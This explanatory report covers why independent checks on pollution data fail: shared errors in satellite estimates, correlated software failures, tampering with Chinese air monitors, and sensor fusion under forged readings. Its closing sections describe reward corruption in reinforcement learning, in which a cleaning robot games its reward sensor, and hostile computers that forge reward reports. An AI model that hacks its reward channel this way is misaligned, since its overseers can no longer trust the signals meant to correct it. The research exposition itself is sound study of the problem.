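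Continuous monitors can still have missing days, but regulators can discourage these gaps. In an interview with Resources, published by the think tank Resources for the Future, Zou described how the Acid Rain Program does this for power plants. If too much of a plant's data is missing, the programme fills the gaps with the highest value from the recent past. A plant that switches off its monitor on a day of high emissions may then get a worse record than if it had left the monitor on. Zou said very little data goes missing under this rule.

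Even a monitor with no gaps can help a polluter who sees the readings quickly enough. In 2017, the Texas environmental regulator gave a company readings from an air monitor every five minutes. According to a media report that the inspectors cite, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and reduce the pollution that a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma's regulator gave one of the same company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings within the limits.

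## When do two measurements share the same error?

Correlated errors can arise when two honest measurements depend on the same faulty input.

### One satellite, two chemistry corrections

Changing only the chemistry correction, f/D, raised Kuhlmann and colleagues' NOx estimates for eighteen power plants by 58%. Both sets of estimates used the same TROPOMI images and wind data for 2021.

The global correction comes from a model of the world's atmosphere with cells roughly 200 km across. The local one comes from a simulation fine enough to follow a single plume. In a real plume, nitric oxide turns into nitrogen dioxide mainly by reacting with ozone. This takes time because the wind has to mix in fresh ozone. A coarse model spreads the plant's emissions across a whole cell, so it converts nitric oxide too early and overstates how much nitrogen dioxide the satellite can detect. It also gives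 NOx a lifetime of about five hours in summer, compared with 2.5 hours in the local correction. At the Jänschwalde plant in Germany, the typical correction factor was 1.6 with the global method and 2.6 with the local one.

The table covers the seven plants that had almost no other large reported source within 30 km. Emissions are in kilotonnes a year.

| Plant | Reported | Satellite, global correction | Satellite, local correction |
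|---|---|---|---|
| Bełchatów, Poland | 25.8 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Kozienice, Poland | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Jänschwalde, Germany | 11.6 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Intermountain, Utah | 9.6 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Labadie, Missouri | 7.2 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| New Madrid, Missouri | 14.5 | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| Thomas Hill, Missouri | 10.8 | 6.7 | 10.4 |

With the global correction, the satellite estimate was below the reported emissions at all eighteen sites, by 31% on average. With the local correction, eleven estimates were above the reported figure and seven below, so the eighteen low results came mostly from one error that all the estimates shared. Treating the results as independent coin tosses would put the chance of eighteen low results at 1 in 262,144 and make them look like overwhelming evidence that power plants overstate their emissions.

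Kuhlmann and colleagues say the same error made earlier satellite estimates lower than the readings of stack monitors, which American and European rules require to be accurate to about 10%. Different ways of calculating emissions had given largely consistent answers, but comparing them did not reveal the error because it did not test the chemistry.

The local correction could be wrong too. The researchers derived it from simulations of two days in May 2018 at Jänschwalde and applied it to every plant. If they had used the simulation of Bełchatów instead, the ratio of NOx to nitrogen dioxide would have been about 10% higher everywhere. The local estimates also agree well with reported emissions only when all the large sources within 30 km are counted. On average, the estimates were 34% higher than the reported emissions of the eighteen plants alone.

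### How a low check passes a false report

Suppose the satellite estimate is b times the true emissions, and a plant reports a fraction s of what it emits. The regulator investigates if the satellite estimate exceeds the report by more than 20%. The plant escapes investigation when:

b / s ≤ 1.2

If the check is accurate (b = 1), the plant has to report at least 83% of its emissions to pass. With the average bias of the global correction (b = 0.69), it can pass by reporting as little as 58%. It would also pass a check against a second satellite if both sets of analysts used the same chemistry.

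### Inputs in common

Methane estimates need no such chemistry, but they share other inputs. Of the fifteen teams in *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, seven took their wind speeds from ERA5, a European weather database. Kuhlmann and colleagues used it too. Another six teams relied on one of two American databases, so thirteen of the fifteen depended on three sources of wind data. Three teams used the same formula to convert the wind speed at 10 metres into the effective wind speed of a plume. The teams' wind speeds agreed only weakly to moderately with a gauge at the test site.

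Analysts also tend to look for methane in the same way. According to *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025), the dominant method is a matched filter, which compares the light in each pixel with a template of how methane absorbs it. The template comes from a simulation that needs tables of methane's absorption at each wavelength. The study compares satellites that pass over the same landfill or gas facility at nearly the same time. Such comparisons are a good way to find a fault in one instrument, but an error in the tables could shift every satellite's result in the same direction.

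Two inventories can share an error because one is built from the other. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that a global inventory called CAMS-GLOB-ANT still listed emissions of 4 kilotonnes a year from the Gorgas power plant in Alabama, which had closed in 2019. The inventory is based on a version of EDGAR that used a list of power plants from 2009, so finding Gorgas in both inventories would have counted as only one piece of evidence. The problem is fixed in more recent versions of EDGAR.

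A satellite estimate can also agree with an inventory because it used that inventory as its prior. Witt, van der A and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A detailed comparison of the Dutch emission inventory with satellite-derived NOx emissions*. Their calculation starts from an inventory only on the first day, and each later day starts from the previous day's result. They discard the first 200 days, after which the inventory no longer has any effect.

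The Dutch inventory still influenced the satellite estimate, because the researchers revised their method partly in response to a comparison between the two. The inventory put the country's 2019 emissions at 76 kilotonnes (measured as nitrogen), while the satellite method gave 44 before the revision and 68 after it. The main correction was also justified independently of the inventory, because on winter days with strong winds from the north and west, the satellite data had shown almost no nitrogen dioxide over the Netherlands, or even impossible negative amounts.

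Analysts who search for faults while two figures disagree, and stop once they match, may leave in place errors that help the figures match. The revised figure therefore supports the inventory somewhat less than it would have if the researchers had settled the method beforehand. Witt and colleagues call the two datasets completely independent, which is fair as a description of the data but less so of how the method developed.

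### What ten estimates are worth

Statisticians can express the cost of shared error as a loss of sample size. Suppose n estimates each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is:

Var(average) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

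m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten estimates with r = 0.5, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8. If each estimate has a standard error of 30%, the average of ten independent estimates has an error of 9.5%, but with r = 0.5 the error is 22%. Adding more estimates barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Three estimates with a correlation of only 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, which is more than any number of estimates with a correlation of 0.5 can provide. A regulator with money for more checks should therefore usually spend it on a different kind of check.

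Kuhlmann and colleagues assume a 30% error in each image, because emissions vary from one satellite pass to the next, and a 10% error that all the images share. If those were the only errors, r, the correlation between two images' errors, would be 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1. The 87 usable images of Jänschwalde would then be equivalent to 87/(1 + 86 × 0.1), or about nine, independent images.

### When both checks miss

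The same reasoning applies to checks that either catch a problem or miss it. If each of two checks misses a fraction p of cases, and their misses have a correlation r, then:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of leaks. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of leaks. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as many. The second check then misses 60% of the leaks that the first one missed (0.12/0.2), instead of 20%.

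Misses can easily correlate this strongly when both checks are satellites that need sunlight and a clear sky. A ground monitor that works at night and under cloud could miss just as many leaks overall and still be a better partner for a satellite. (The formula describes honest misses. Someone who forges both readings can make the correlation whatever they like.)

### Releasing a known amount

Comparing estimates cannot reveal an error they all share, so somebody has to know the true figure. In a single-blind controlled-release test, the teams estimating a metered release do not know how much gas came out, or whether any did.

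Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, ran one of these tests in the Arizona desert over two months in 2022. They scheduled 82 methane releases at rates from zero to 1.6 tonnes an hour, and six teams submitted 134 results. The teams correctly detected a release 46 times, missed one 41 times, and never reported methane when there was none. Of their emission rate estimates, 55% were within 50% of the metered rate.

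The test had two stages, to separate wind errors from other errors. In the first, teams took wind data from weather databases. After the teams submitted their results, the researchers gave them readings from a wind gauge at the site and let them estimate again. If several teams had used the same database and their errors shrank together in the second stage, the database would be the likely source of the shared error.

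The test that supplied the wind comparison above ran throughout 2025 and included twelve satellite systems. About a third of the events were blanks. The researchers fitted a line to each team's estimates against the metered rates. A slope of 1 means the estimates rose by the same amount as the metered rates. GHGSat's slope was 0.83 (95% range 0.66 to 1.00), and Carbon Mapper's, from Tanager-1 images, was 0.94 (0.65 to 1.24).

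Eight teams analysed images from the German satellite EnMAP, and all eight had slopes below 1, from 0.39 to 0.95. Every team depended on the same images, so treating their agreement as strong evidence of a bias would be another case of counting one thing several times. Taken separately, only two of the eight slopes differed from 1 by more than chance would readily explain.

Missed detections were less widely shared. The EMIT instrument passed over seven releases in suitable conditions. A model described in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) detected five of them, and a sixth plume appeared in its methane map but fell below its reporting threshold. Two of the teams in the 2025 test detected all seven. A second analysis of the same image can therefore be useful, at least when the weakness is in the first analysis and not in the image.

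Both tests took place under favourable conditions, because the ground was bright and the teams knew exactly where to look. An error that appears only over dark or varied ground could affect every team's results and go unnoticed.

### Programs that failed together

Separate teams can make the same mistake even when they share nothing but the problem. The best-known evidence comes from software. Engineers who need a very reliable program sometimes have different programmers each write a version, run the versions side by side and accept the majority answer. This is called N-version programming, and the usual argument for it depends on the versions failing independently.

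In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

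Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The results imply that the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while both programs in the average pair failed together 13 times. A system that needed only one of its two programs to be right would have failed about 54 times less often than a single program, compared with about 1,900 times less often if failures had been independent.

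The formula for joint misses shows why the prediction was so inaccurate. Two programs that each fail 700 times in a million would, if independent, fail together about once in two million cases. A correlation of 0.02 raises that to about 29 in two million, and the same correlation would multiply the joint failure rate by even more if failures were rarer.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the programmers had not copied one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

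The experiment used one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

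More testing cannot always show whether two measurements share the same error. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence for programs that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion cases, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

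*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Versions from one model may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, and the same concern applies to AI judges that grade other systems' work.

Knight and Leveson suggested not leaving diversity to chance. Hardware designers look for ways all copies of a part could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures. An environmental agency could do the same by requiring its second team to use a different weather database and chemistry model from the first.

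## What happens when the polluter can influence the second measurement too?

Two measurements can agree even without interference if they share an error, but a polluter who can influence both can make them agree on purpose. Suppose one plant emits 100 tonnes, reports 60 and gets the second measurement down to 60 as well. Another plant emits 100 tonnes and reports 90, and the second measurement, which nobody has interfered with, is 100. A regulator who looks only at the gap between the two figures will investigate the second plant, even though its report was more accurate.

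A polluter can reach a channel in four ways: by interfering with the instrument, by changing the air around it, by winning over the people who run it, or by getting its funding or legal basis removed. (Timing pollution to avoid a monitor's schedule, as some American polluters seem to have done, requires none of these.)

The best evidence on influence over instruments, air and operators comes from China's ambient monitors, where the measured party was the city government. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) explains that the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005. For years, the cities' own environmental bureaus supplied the air quality data.

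### Automatic reporting

The bureaus collected readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly fine-particle readings that were typically higher than the official figures. In 2013 and 2014 the government automated the monitoring network in three waves.

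Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how much cities had been under-reporting pollution. They collected daily readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 654 stations in 123 cities, along with the date each city automated. The cities kept the same method and equipment for measuring PM10. The main difference was that readings now went to the central government in real time, so a sudden jump on that date would suggest a change in reporting rather than in air quality.

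The researchers estimated the jump with this equation, given here in simplified form:

P = β × Auto + f(days) + controls + ε

P is the PM10 level that a station reported on a given day. Auto is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on, and f(days) is a trend that can differ before and after it. The controls cover the station, the month and the weather, and ε is unexplained variation. β is the jump in reported PM10 at the switch.

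Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite readings of particles in the air column showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities.

Cities could automate before their deadline, so some might have chosen a date to disguise the change. The researchers repeated the calculation with the 84 cities that switched on the deadline and found a larger jump of 57 micrograms. That estimate depends heavily on the seasonal adjustment, because the deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution in China is near its winter peak.

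A third estimate was lower. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on data from after automation to predict PM10 from satellite and weather readings, then applied it to the earlier period. They estimated that the true average was 24 micrograms, or 29%, above the reported one. The size of the under-reporting is uncertain, but all three estimates are large.

Cities appear to have under-reported PM10 because it determined their official pollution index more than 90% of the time. They had little to gain from under-reporting other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% when monitoring was automated, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Not every city misreported. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10, and the increases tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

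### Cotton and water

Automation made it much harder to edit the readings, but officials could still interfere with what the instruments sampled. A Xi'an court case summarised by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, shows how simple this could be.

The station belonged to the national network, and a company from Wuhan maintained it under contract to the environment ministry. When the station moved to a university roof in February 2016, a defendant whom the summary calls Li got hold of the key and memorised the password to the monitors. Li and others then blocked the samplers with cotton yarn, and two of them deleted surveillance footage.

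Readings from nearby stations helped expose them. On the evening of 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The next afternoon it jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while the nearby average barely changed. The national monitoring centre had noticed the unusually low figures in an audit, and in 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

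The comparison worked because the neighbouring stations were still recording the dirty air. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, the tampering was more extensive. Hou (2018), in the China Daily article *City told to correct problems of false air data*, reports that people interfered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. Hou also reports that the head of the city's environmental bureau had asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The helpers were promised 3,000 yuan a month and received masks and helmets to hide their identities.

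The national centre noticed abnormal data from Linfen too, and inspectors confirmed the tampering. But this took almost a year, compared with a few weeks in Xi'an. One possible reason is that comparing stations within a city is less useful when somebody has tampered with several of them.

Other officials cleaned the air around the instrument instead of tampering with it. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) describes the use of "mist cannons", which spray fine droplets that wash dust out of the air, near a monitoring site in Jiangxi province. The environment ministry reported similar violations at a tourist site in Henan. It did not say how much the spraying had changed the readings.

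In such a case, the instrument accurately measures the sprayed air around it, which is cleaner than the air most residents breathe, so testing the instrument would find no fault. A satellite that averages over several kilometres could reveal the difference, because the small patch of sprayed air would barely affect its reading.

The penalties in Jiangxi were light. Officials received warnings and demerits, the driver of the water truck lost his job, and the ministry admitted that it lacked effective punishments for interference. None of these cases shows how common tampering was. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that before automation, officials usually manipulated data by reporting selectively or giving false figures, and spraying may have been less common than its news coverage suggests.

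### Giving the stations to outside firms

By the time of the Linfen and Jiangxi cases, the central government had taken control of the stations from the cities. In late 2015 it invited bids to run them, and private firms took over during 2016. The ministry divided the country into 12 lots and gave two lots each to six large suppliers of monitoring equipment.

The design had several safeguards. Each firm worked across many provinces, which was meant to prevent close ties with local officials. Most provinces had two firms, probably so that the ministry could compare neighbouring cities. The ministry also paid all the operating costs, so cities did not pay their own monitors. Audit reforms in India similarly stopped factories from paying their auditors directly.

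Nothing prevented a city from hiring the same firm for other work, however. Local environmental bureaus also buy equipment and services for their own monitoring, for example in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues found 431 contracts between these bureaus and the six firms from 2015 to 2018, and tested whether cities began to favour the firm that ran their national stations. Their equation was, in simplified form:

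Contract = β × Own × After + controls + ε

Each observation covers one city, one firm and one quarter. Contract is 1 if the city signed a contract with the firm in that quarter, and 0 otherwise. Own is 1 if the firm ran the city's national stations, and After is 1 from the start of 2016. The controls account for lasting differences between city–firm pairs, and for changes in how much business each city gave out and each firm won.

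The chance of a contract with the city's own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points, relative to a base of 12.5%. That base is high because it covers only the 128 city–firm pairs that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all pairs, the chance rose by 1.2 points from a base of 0.9%. Both increases are large relative to their bases, but only 34 of the roughly 290 cities compared gave their own monitor a contract.

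The increase could have an innocent explanation, since a firm that runs a city's stations gets to know the bureau and may become the natural choice for similar work. Fisman and colleagues reply that familiarity should build up gradually, whereas the contracts increased abruptly when the reform began. They also found no larger effect where the firm's headquarters was far from the city, which is where a new introduction should matter most. They acknowledge that neither point is decisive.

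### What happened to the readings

Familiarity also cannot easily explain the changes after a city signed its first contract with its monitor. The table gives these changes in log points, with standard errors, from daily data for 2016 to 2018. PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5 micrometres across.

| Measurement | Change after the contract |
|---|---|
| PM2.5, station | −0.056 ± 0.018 |
| PM10, station | −0.042 ± 0.017 |
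| Air quality index, station | −0.033 ± 0.014 |
| PM2.5, satellite-based | +0.001 ± 0.016 |
| PM2.5, station minus satellite-based | −0.056 ± 0.021 |

Station readings of PM2.5 fell by about 5%, while the satellite-based estimate did not change. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, making it stronger statistical evidence than the discrepancy at the Chinese coal plants, which was at most 1.8 standard errors.

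The researchers also compared these cities with others that hired one of the other five firms in the same month, in case cities buy monitoring equipment when they are also cleaning up in other ways. Relative to those cities, station PM2.5 fell even more, by 0.082, and the satellite-based estimate still did not change. The drop seems to have depended on hiring the firm that ran the stations.

The satellite-based figures are much less precise than the station readings, as Fisman and colleagues acknowledge. They come from a NASA dataset that combines satellite observations with an atmospheric model, in cells more than 50 kilometres across. If a city closed one dirty factory beside a station, the station could correctly record a drop in pollution while the average for the whole cell hardly changed.

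The researchers therefore also used direct satellite readings of particles in the air column, at a resolution of 1 kilometre. The average within 5 kilometres of the stations did not fall after a contract either. A real improvement across a whole district is thus unlikely, though there may have been one in the few streets around a station.

Nobody observed a city agreeing to give a firm contracts in exchange for low readings, and the study does not establish how the readings fell. Fisman and colleagues doubt that the firms altered the data directly, because the stations transmitted readings automatically. They suspect that trucks sprayed water, partly because readings dropped less after a contract in rainy periods, when spraying would make less difference. If so, cities may have given firms contracts in return for their silence or help.

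### Who benefited

Officials who could still be promoted had the most to gain. By convention, city leaders are unlikely to be promoted after 57. The researchers looked at the age of each city's party secretary, its most powerful official, at the national congress in March 2018, excluding four large cities where leaders retire later. Where the secretary was over 57, the reform had no significant effect on contracts with the city's own monitor (0.035 ± 0.046). Where the secretary was 57 or younger, the effect was 21.8 percentage points larger.

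Some factories benefited too. After a contract, those within 15 kilometres of a station became less likely to be penalised for air pollution, relative to those 30 to 45 kilometres away. The relative drop was 2.7 percentage points a quarter, from a base of 2.9%, but much of it came from more penalties further away. A calculation that separates the two effects implies that the chance of a penalty fell by 0.9 points for nearby factories and rose by 1.3 points for distant ones.

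The factories near stations were larger on average and emitted more. Officials therefore seem to have moved enforcement away from the factories that mattered most to the economy and to air quality. Penalties for other pollution, such as noise and water pollution, did not change in this way.

### How much of the improvement was lost

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the improvement from the reform in cities that gave their monitors contracts, though this is one of the study's least certain estimates.

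The calculation covers only cities with above-average pollution at the start, and uses satellite-based PM2.5 from the last quarters of 2015 and 2018. Cities with contracts did worse than the others by 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre. The researchers compared this with an earlier estimate, by Axbard and Deng, that real-time monitoring had reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms:

0.56 / 0.86 = 65%, and 0.56 / 0.42 = 133%

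The benchmark is thus the benefit of automatic monitoring. The study does not measure the benefit of handing the stations to outside firms. The 0.56 is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.11 to 1.0, so the share could be anything from 13% to about 240%. Less polluted cities with contracts did not differ significantly from those without.

Cities also chose whether to sign contracts, and those that did were larger and more polluted. The researchers argue that this is more likely to hide the effect on station readings than to exaggerate it. For example, a firm hoping for work might lower the readings before it had a contract, which would make the later drop look smaller. Firms could in principle have exaggerated the drop by keeping readings high until the city paid, but readings did not rise before contracts, and a city could have reported such a firm to the central government.

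It is also unclear when each station changed hands during 2016. Leaving that year out gives a somewhat larger drop in PM2.5 (0.070), but the change in PM10 is no longer statistically significant. The study stops in 2018, so it does not show whether the same thing happened under later contracts.

The combined evidence that some cities influenced their monitors is good, but there is only poor evidence on how much cleaner the air would have been without that influence. The ministry could have barred firms from taking other work in the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues point out that this might have deterred firms from bidding for the stations at all.

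### Paying the person who maintains the monitor

Polluters can also influence stack monitors. In March 2021, during heavy pollution, authorities in the steelmaking city of Tangshan ordered the Songting steel company to halt production, but inspectors found it still operating.

Caixin's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021) describes the prosecution's account. A branch of Focused Photonics, a large monitoring company, had maintained Songting's monitors since 2016. Its employees discovered that the mill had unplugged sampling tubes to manipulate the readings. Three of them allegedly helped the mill evade the authorities instead of reporting this. One, Zhao, asked for a monthly fee to keep quiet, and the mill paid him 200,000 yuan in two months.

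Tangshan's environmental bureau said that employees of a second monitoring firm had destroyed monitoring devices and networks to help another mill, Jinma, falsify its data, according to Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*. The province ordered checks on two other monitoring companies, including Focused Photonics, and said it would blacklist any it found guilty.

The Star's *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data* (2022) reports that in January 2022 the city announced prison sentences of six to 18 months for 47 officials at four mills, including Songting and Jinma. Mining.com's longer version of the article adds that Songting and one other mill were fined between 4 million and 7 million yuan. The announcement confirms that the mills interfered with their monitors, but because all 47 officials worked for the steel companies, it does not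 settle the charges against the three former employees of the monitoring firm.

The two kinds of influence at Songting reinforced each other. A technician who visits regularly is likely to notice an unplugged tube. But once the technician is on the mill's payroll, the maintenance visits that should expose the tampering help to hide it. A regulator who counted the mill's report and the maintenance firm's records as two channels would have had only one. The inspectors discovered the tampering by separately checking whether the mill was running.

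### Closing the channel

A government can also end a measurement openly, by withdrawing its funding or the rule that requires it. The United States has recently done or proposed this for measurements that serve as cross-checks.

In March 2025, for example, the US State Department stopped publishing air readings from its embassies and consulates, whose monitors had helped discredit Beijing's official figures. It said funding constraints had led it to turn off the network that carried the data. Without those readings, researchers studying a later reform could not repeat Greenstone and colleagues' check against consulate data.

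The White House's budget request for 2026 also proposed ending NASA's two Orbiting Carbon Observatory missions, which measure the carbon dioxide column from space. NASA said that both had continued beyond their original missions and that ending them fitted the president's agenda and budget priorities. The request was not final, because Congress decides what to fund.

The EPA's proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 source categories would remove the other half of the comparison, the reported emissions. When the agency announced the proposal in September 2025, it called the programme red tape that did nothing to improve air quality and estimated that the proposal could save businesses up to $2.4 billion.

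These reasons do not show that polluters were behind any of the decisions. Instruments and reports cost money, and old missions eventually have to end. But the EPA's argument against reporting is weak, because a reporting programme is meant to supply information, and regulators can't tell whether a plant's emissions are falling if nobody records them.

Ending a measurement openly is less deceptive than blocking a sampler, because it leaves an obvious gap rather than a false number, but it can affect far more sites at once. Having different owners for different instruments gives some protection. Companies and charities can keep their own methane satellites running without federal money, but they cannot require a plant to report its emissions.

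## How many honest signals are needed when some are forged?

A regulator with several channels can often work out the true emissions even if a polluter has forged some of them, as long as most channels are honest and the regulator knows how many could be forged at most. Engineers who design cars and robots have studied the same problem, because an attacker who takes over a speed sensor can make it report any speed.

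### Keeping the values that enough sensors support

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method in which each sensor reports a range instead of a single number, and a correct sensor's range contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f ranges contain the true value, so the overseer can rule out any value that lies in fewer than n − f ranges. The fusion interval runs from the lowest remaining value to the highest.

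Suppose a plant emits 100 kilograms an hour, and five instruments each report a range 20 kilograms wide. Three are honest and report 90–110 (A), 95–115 (B) and 85–105 (C). The plant has forged the reports from the other two, D and E. The regulator assumes that at most two ranges are wrong, so it keeps only values that lie in at least three.

If the plant sets D and E to 50–70, only two ranges contain those values, so the regulator discards them. The three honest ranges overlap between 95 and 105, which becomes the fusion interval. D and E lie entirely outside it, so the regulator also learns that both are wrong.

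A more careful forger would set D and E to 70–90. Both then overlap with C between 85 and 90, so three ranges contain those values and the fusion interval widens to 85–105. It still contains the true value, but its midpoint drops from 100 to 95, and the regulator has no proof that D or E is wrong. The plant cannot push the lower end below 85, because any value contained in three ranges must be within the range of at least one honest instrument.

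Now suppose the plant captures C as well and sets all three to 50–70. If the regulator still assumes that at most two instruments are wrong, the fusion interval is 50–70, which excludes the true value, and the regulator would flag the two honest instruments as faulty. The regulator could instead allow for three wrong instruments and keep any value that lies in at least two ranges. The interval would then be 50–110, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use. The plant could widen it further by forging lower readings.

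| Forged ranges | Wrong sensors allowed for | Fusion interval | Sensors identified as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E at 50–70 | 2 | 95–105 | D and E |
| D and E at 70–90 | 2 | 85–105 | None |
| C, D and E at 50–70 | 2 | 50–70 | A and B |
| C, D and E at 50–70 | 3 | 50–110 | None |

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, give Marzullo's general bounds, in which ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number:

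- If f < ⌈n/3⌉, the fusion interval is no wider than the range of some correct sensor.
- If ⌈n/3⌉ ≤ f < ⌈n/2⌉, it is no wider than the range of some sensor, but that sensor may be a forged one.
- If f ≥ ⌈n/2⌉, it can be arbitrarily wide.

An overseer therefore needs at least three sensors to tolerate one forgery and five to tolerate two. The stronger guarantee, in which a correct sensor limits the width, requires at least four sensors for one forgery and seven for two.

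Two channels, such as a plant's report and a satellite estimate, are not enough if either might be forged. Park, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* that if two ranges do not overlap, at least one must be wrong. But the mismatch does not show which one.

Honest mistakes also count towards f. If five instruments report independent 95% ranges, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one misses the true value. Two satellite estimates that share a faulty chemistry correction could both miss the true value, which would use up an allowance of two and leave no room for a forged signal.

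### Precise instruments and late reports

Ivanov and colleagues show that capturing the most precise sensors can make the worst-case fusion interval much wider, so they advise designers to protect those sensors first. Capturing the least precise sensors does not widen it, because an honest sensor with a wide range could have stretched the interval just as far. At a power plant, the most precise instrument is usually the stack monitor, which the plant itself runs.

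An attacker also gains from seeing the other readings before sending a forged one, because it can then tell how far it can stretch the fusion interval without being caught. Ivanov and colleagues considered five sensors, four with ranges 5 units wide and one with a range 20 units wide, and let an attacker control two of them. The fusion interval averaged 6.7 units when the most precise sensors reported first and 10.3 when they reported last. A regulator could limit this advantage by collecting plants' figures before publishing the satellite estimates.

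A forged figure can do more harm if it is plausible. *AutoPilot* (2026) describes a system that learns from rewards reported by several computers, some of them hostile. In one attack, the hostile computers estimated what the honest ones would report, then chose their own figures to make every action seem equally good. A system that simply averaged the reports would then have nothing to learn from. Discarding outliers protected the system, but this relied on most of the computers being honest.

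### When only the state itself reports its reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a learner that moves between situations, called states, and receives a reward in each. They distinguish the true reward R(s), which reflects what the designers want in state s, from the observed reward R̂(s), which the learner actually receives. A corruption function C connects them:

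R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

In a state without corruption, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1.

If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no learner can do well in general. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both observations may be correct, or both may be reversed, so that the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot would observe the same rewards either way, however long it explored.

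If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its average true reward is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. A robot that knew which case it was in could earn 1 in either. The regret, which is the difference between these rewards, is therefore 1 − p or p, and the larger of the two is at least a half. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Their proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that produces the same observations.

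Capping the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which a learner can lose almost everything even though at most two states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, long-run regret approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step, both for a learner that maximises observed reward and for nearly any learner that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. The learner observes each state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation will contradict a corrupt state's inflated reward.

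### Observing a state from elsewhere

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the learner can observe the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. A corrupt state affects what the learner observes while there, including any information about the other state. Each pair in the table lists the reward of state 1, then state 2.

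| What the learner can observe | From state 1 | From state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state only | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, which the cap rules out. Two observers are enough here only because they agree. If state 1 had shown (0, 1) and state 2 had shown (1, 1), the learner could not have told which was corrupt, though a third observer would have settled it.

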